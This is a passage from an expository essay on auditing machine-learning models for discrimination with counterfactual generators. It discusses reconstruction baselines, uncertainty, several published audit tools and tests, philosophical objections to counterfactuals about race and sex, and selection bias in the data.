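| 78, pass | 69.4, pass | 75.4, pass | 84, pass |

Reconstruction alone changes the decision for the applicant with 70 points from pass to fail. Comparing the altered records with the originals gives one changed decision and an average rise of 2.2 points. Comparing them with the reconstructions gives two changed decisions and an average rise of 6.0 points, which match the true values.

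Even the better comparison picks the applicants with 67 and 70 points, although group membership decides the result for those with 64 and 67. An auditor who wants to name individuals could consider only people whose reconstruction gets the same decision as their real record. That rule removes the applicant with 70 points and keeps the one with 67, but it still misses the one with 64.

An audit report should include the share of decisions that change when the generator reconstructs each person's data without changing the protected attribute. If that share is about as large as the share that change when the attribute is changed, the generator is too inaccurate to support findings about individuals.

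### Uncertainty

Randomly drawing the latent code adds uncertainty, but this is the easiest kind to reduce because the auditor can take more draws. With the more accurate decoder from earlier (error of standard deviation 2), the applicant with 64 points passes in about 72% of draws. An estimate of this rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 20 draws and 2 percentage points with 500. The auditor should use the same draws for the reconstruction and the altered record, because random differences between separate draws would change some decisions.

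An auditor cannot make up for a small sample of people by drawing more codes for each person. If 13% of decisions change in a sample of 500 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 16%. With 50 people, it runs from about 4% to 22%.

Retraining the generator can change the result further. Suppose five generators, each trained from a new random start on a new random sample of the training records, give rates of 9%, 11%, 12%, 14% and 17%. A larger audit sample would not narrow this spread, because the spread comes from differences between the generators. Rissanen and Marttinen's runs on the twin records showed similar instability, so an audit based on one trained generator understates its uncertainty.

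The causal assumptions can matter more than all of this. The next table gives the share of the disadvantaged group who failed the test but would have passed with A = 0. The assumptions behind each row fit the observed scores equally well.

| Assumption | Failed, would have passed |
|---|---|
| Equal backgrounds, same ranking in both groups | 13% |
| Equal backgrounds, reversed ranking | 21% |
| Backgrounds 0.2 standard deviations lower for reasons other than A, same ranking | 8% |
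| Backgrounds 0.4 standard deviations lower for reasons other than A, same ranking | 3% |

The range from 3% to 21% is three times as wide as the sampling interval for 500 people. Nothing in the records makes one row more probable than another, so the range is not a confidence interval and averaging the rows would be a mistake. The auditor should report each figure with its assumption and let people who know the school argue about which assumptions are plausible.

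### An autoencoder detector for embeddings

ShortKit-ML is a software toolkit for detecting shortcuts, which are cues a model relies on when it should not. Critical Data's *Generative CVAE Counterfactual Detection* describes one of the toolkit's detectors, which applies a conditional autoencoder to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. After the autoencoder changes the group, 50 optimization steps adjust the resulting embedding until a small network predicts the new group from it, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

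A second classifier, the probe, scores the original and altered embeddings. By default it is a logistic regression that the toolkit trains on the task labels, though the user can supply another. The detector reports a shortcut if the mean score difference exceeds 0.0001 in either direction and more than 1% of samples show a large change.

These thresholds are a weak basis for a finding. The probe compares altered embeddings with the originals instead of with reconstructions, so reconstruction error could produce a difference of 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. The rule can also miss discrimination that runs in both directions. If half the scores rise by 0.3 and half fall by 0.3, the mean change is zero and the detector reports nothing.

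The optimization steps may also exaggerate the change, because even a correct counterfactual often only partly shows the new group. Critical Data also warns that the thresholds are sensitive to noise and dataset size, that results vary between random seeds, and that the detector handles only two groups. The detector is better suited to finding models that need a closer look than to measuring how unfair they are.

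### A hypothesis test for X-ray classifiers

In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) test whether a chest X-ray classifier depends on the patient's self-reported race. An autoencoder compresses each image, a diffusion model generates new compressed images for a chosen race, and another network removes information about race from the code Z.

Let g(a, z) be the classifier's average prediction for images with race a and code z, and let h(z) be its average over all races. The test asks whether

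E[Ŷ g(A, Z)] = E[Ŷ h(Z)].

The difference between the two sides equals the average of (g − h)², so it is zero only if race does not affect the prediction once the code is fixed. Suppose two racial groups are the same size and, for the same code, the classifier gives one a 50% chance of disease and the other 30%. Then h is 40% and the difference is 0.1², or 0.01. It would also be 0.01 if the two groups' percentages were swapped, so the result does not show which group the classifier treats worse.

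The researchers estimate g and h on one dataset and run a t-test on another, which limits the bias from using estimated functions. They applied the test to 100 classifiers on each of two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. As a benchmark, they used the share of cases in which setting the patient's race left the average prediction unchanged. The test's p-values tracked this benchmark more closely than those from tests of demographic parity or equal error rates. For two conditions in CheXpert, the other tests rejected nearly all the classifiers that were mostly unaffected by race by this measure, while the new test did not.

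On real X-rays, however, Ma and colleagues have to calculate the reference value with their own generator. Agreement between the test and that value therefore shows only that the test summarizes the generated images well, and the images could still be wrong. They acknowledge that they have not adequately established the key assumption that the latent code captures every relevant factor.

Their generator also shows why an audit needs a reconstruction baseline. When it regenerated X-rays of Black patients in CheXpert without changing race, its error was 340, compared with 242 for an ordinary conditional autoencoder. But a classifier recognized the requested race more often in the generator's images than in the autoencoder's (89% against 81%).

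A p-value is a poor substitute for the two basic measures because it also depends on the number of images. A trivial dependence on race becomes statistically significant if there are enough images, and a serious one isn't significant if there are too few. The t-test also treats the trained generator as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much the results would vary if the generator were retrained.

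### A hiring audit without a causal model

New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and such audits report selection rates for whole groups. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes auditing each decision instead. The auditor divides the features into "merit" features and protected proxies, sets the proxies to a common "privileged baseline", leaves the merit features alone and scores the candidate again:

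Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with proxies at the baseline).

The method makes two queries per candidate and flags the decision if it changes between them. It needs no generator. Barach tested it on logistic regressions trained on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, not on real hiring systems. In Adult, the proxies were sex, race and being 40 or older.

On Adult, 8.0% of decisions changed. Only 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to success, so the other 7.1% must have gone from success to rejection. This is surprising because the baseline is supposed to be privileged, but age probably explains it. Barach treats older workers as the disadvantaged group because employment law protects them, but in the census data they tend to earn more, so recoding them as younger lowers their scores. Changing one attribute at a time would have separated the effect of age from the effects of the other attributes.

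The size of the shift identified changed decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. This is less impressive than it looks, because the two queries used to calculate the shift also show exactly which decisions changed. A more useful result is that a rival measure, the proxies' share of the total explanation for a score, had an AUC of 0.265, which is worse than chance. It did badly because it ignores how close a candidate is to the threshold, and even a large influence doesn't change the decision for a candidate far below it.

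In COMPAS, 2.7% of decisions changed, nearly all from unfavourable to favourable. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of Black to white defendants' favourable rates from 0.645 to 0.703. In Adult, the ratio of women's to men's success rates rose from 0.078 to 0.449. Both ratios remain below 0.80, the level American regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to merit features, such as education and working hours, that are correlated with the protected attributes.

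In the test-score example, the applicant with 64 points would have had 70 in the other group, but neither way of classifying the score gives her that result. If the auditor classes the score as merit, nothing changes and the audit finds no unfairness. If the auditor classes it as a proxy and sets it to the other group's average of 60, every applicant fails, and she gets the same score as an applicant who had 40.

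*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) uses a still simpler criterion, the attribute flip f(x, a) = f(x, a′). It corrects a model by averaging its predictions under both values of A, and reports 95% confidence intervals for the results. These intervals cannot include the error from leaving the other features unchanged when A is flipped.

### A package of causal metrics

Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 machine learning workshop paper, introduced a Python package of causal fairness metrics. One metric divides the difference in acceptance rates between groups into a direct effect of A, an indirect effect through mediators the user lists, and a spurious effect from confounders the user lists. Another does the same for error rates. A third checks counterfactual fairness for individuals and needs a full causal graph. It generates records under both the observed and the altered value of A,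 so its comparison already includes the reconstruction baseline.

A model of income in the Adult data predicted high earnings at a rate 20.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. The package attributed 16.5 points to the direct effect and 3.9 to education and occupation. In COMPAS, 15.4 points of a 32.6-point gap between Black and white defendants were direct, 7.1 indirect and 10.1 spurious. The direct effect on a model's prediction is calculated with every other input held fixed, so it measures the same thing as flipping the attribute for each person and averaging the changes.

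The error-rate metric requires the auditor to remove the mediators from the model. On the Adult dataset, the reduced model predicted a low income for everyone, which made the metric useless. Even if the metric had been usable, the audit would have described the reduced model rather than the one in use.

The individual results are hard to trust. On the law school data, the average predicted grade was 0.98 higher for white students than for Black students, and the package attributed the whole gap to direct and indirect effects of race. Yet it also estimated that changing a student's race made almost no difference (0.001) and classified the model as counterfactually fair. These findings cannot both be true of the same model under the same graph, because an average effect is the average of individual effects. Mahajan instead presents them as an example of fairness differing between individuals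 and groups. For COMPAS, the effect of changing race is 0.055 in the published table but 55% in the text.

The package includes no statistical tests, and Mahajan describes disagreement between competing causal graphs as an unsolved problem. An auditor could at least repeat the audit under several graphs and report the range of results.

The four designs make different claims about people:

| Design | What the auditor changes | Claim about how the person would have differed |
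|---|---|---|
| ShortKit-ML detector | The embedding | Yes |
| X-ray test | The image | Yes |
| Hiring audit | Listed proxies only | No |
| Metrics package, direct effect | A only | No |
| Metrics package, indirect effect and individual check | A and the features it influences | Yes |

### Whether anyone could have had another race or sex

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states the usual causal test of discrimination as whether a person would have been treated worse "had their race and only their race been different". Some philosophers and legal scholars think this question is confused. Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the problem with the test is its mistaken idea of what race is, not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, which had dominated the debate.

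Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection through modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed while the others stay the same. They compare sex with being Catholic. A graph might show Catholicism causing people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe in papal infallibility. By modularity, every Catholic could then switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. But attending Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it.

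In 1970s data on graduate admissions at Berkeley, 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were accepted. Women applied more often to the competitive departments, and the gap disappeared within departments. The standard causal graph treats department choice as an effect of sex, and an auditor can use it to estimate how admissions would change if sex changed and department choice did not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Rejecting people for having attached earlobes would be arbitrary, but it would not be discrimination in the same sense, because earlobes have no such social meaning. On their view, a model that separates sex from such associations removes what makes sex discrimination a distinct wrong.

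This objection most damages audits that divide an effect into routes, such as the metrics package and path-specific audits, because they depend on separating sex from its supposed effects. It also affects the hiring audit's division between proxies and merit. An audit of the total effect need not separate the routes, but it still treats sex as separate from everything it influences.

The calculations are still meaningful despite this objection. If a classifier rejects one record and accepts another, that is a fact about the classifier, whatever sex is. But the auditor may not be entitled to call the difference "the effect of sex". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead propose diagrams of the practices and beliefs that make up a category, as a basis for debating which treatment is wrong. They do not give a procedure for deciding whether a particular rejection was discriminatory, so an auditor cannot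 yet replace a causal audit with their approach.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow an auditor to change a person's race in a counterfactual. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power relations, an auditor cannot detach it from them and assign a different race to one person. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that perhaps only the view of race as a biological trait fits the method, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

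Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that the counterfactual question has no single answer. To judge whether Nora would have got into a college had she not been Latina, someone must decide which facts about her stay the same, and different choices can give opposite answers. Part of their criticism does not apply to counterfactual fairness, because they describe it as if it were an attribute flip. But they also ask how anyone knows which features depend on race, and that question applies to every generator that needs a graph or a list of unaffected features. They offer ten sets of questions to answer before an analysis and do not call for a ban. The questions include what the designers take race to be and what they lose by turning it into a variable. An auditor could answer them when writing down the causal assumptions.

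### Changing what the model perceives

Kusner and colleagues suggested that researchers could intervene on the perception of race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends a version of this suggestion. Many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race rather than race itself, as when researchers send employers identical applications under different names. These experiments require no assumption about how an applicant's life would have gone if their race had been different. Weinberger considers this compatible with the view that race is socially constructed.

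The reply works well for the hiring audit and for attribute flips, which change what a model receives and measure its response. Barach limits the method to how much influence a scorer gives the proxies and makes no claim about causes in the wider world. The reply is less helpful for an autoencoder audit. The applicant's extra six points are a claim about the score she would have had, not a signal of her group that the school might misread. An audit restricted to signals would leave her score at 64 and miss the unfairness.

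The X-ray test falls between these cases. One can read its images as changing only the patterns from which a classifier might infer race. But those patterns may include differences in hospital equipment or in how ill patients were when X-rayed, because the generator learns whatever goes with self-reported race in the data.

Even a signal audit requires judgement about whether a postcode, a school or a gap in employment counts as a signal of race. Weinberger accepts that this depends partly on sociological and moral questions. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues that researchers can test for discrimination, but that every test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires, and that studies of perceived race rarely defend either. The list of merit features in the hiring audit therefore needs its own justification.

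### People missing from the data

Selection is a problem even if we accept that sex can be a cause. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* points out that assuming men and women have equal backgrounds makes sex resemble the treatment in a randomized trial. Under that assumption, if the men who applied to a law school had been born female, their records as a group would look like those of the women who applied. A generator would give every male student from the 1950s a counterfactual grade average, even though most of them would probably not have gone to college had they been female, and so would have had no grade average.

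The assumption can also lead to unfair treatment. For example, an applicant's disability might halve the hours she can study, yet she still earns grades good enough to apply. She would probably have done exceptionally well without the disability. But a generator trained on applicants under the assumption that disabled and non-disabled applicants have equal backgrounds turns her into an average applicant without a disability.

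The paper gives the exact condition under which selection does no harm. Let S = 1 for people in the dataset, and let S(a′) indicate whether someone would have been in it with the other value of A. For every kind of record x, the condition is

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′).

Suppose 10% of women and 20% of men apply. Under the condition, a woman whose record gives her a 30% chance of applying would have had a 60% chance as a man. A woman with a 60% chance would have had a 120% chance, which is impossible, so the condition fails if any woman's record gives her more than a 50% chance of applying.

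Selection therefore affects every design that gives the groups the same distribution of latent codes, including the ShortKit-ML detector and the X-ray test, whose data come only from people who had an X-ray. It also affects the metrics package, unless the user's confounders account for who was included in the data.

An auditor can reduce the problem by training the generator on a wider population than the one under audit. For the school, that means everyone who took the test, not just the students it admitted. This works if admission depended only on recorded features, because the score then contains the same information about a person's background whether or not the school admitted her. For sex, the auditor could even use a survey of the general population, where the assumption of equal backgrounds is most plausible. For race, the assumption is unreasonable even there, according to the paper.

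The hiring audit avoids this problem because it never infers a background. But it can only rescore candidates who applied, so it cannot detect discrimination that kept people from applying.
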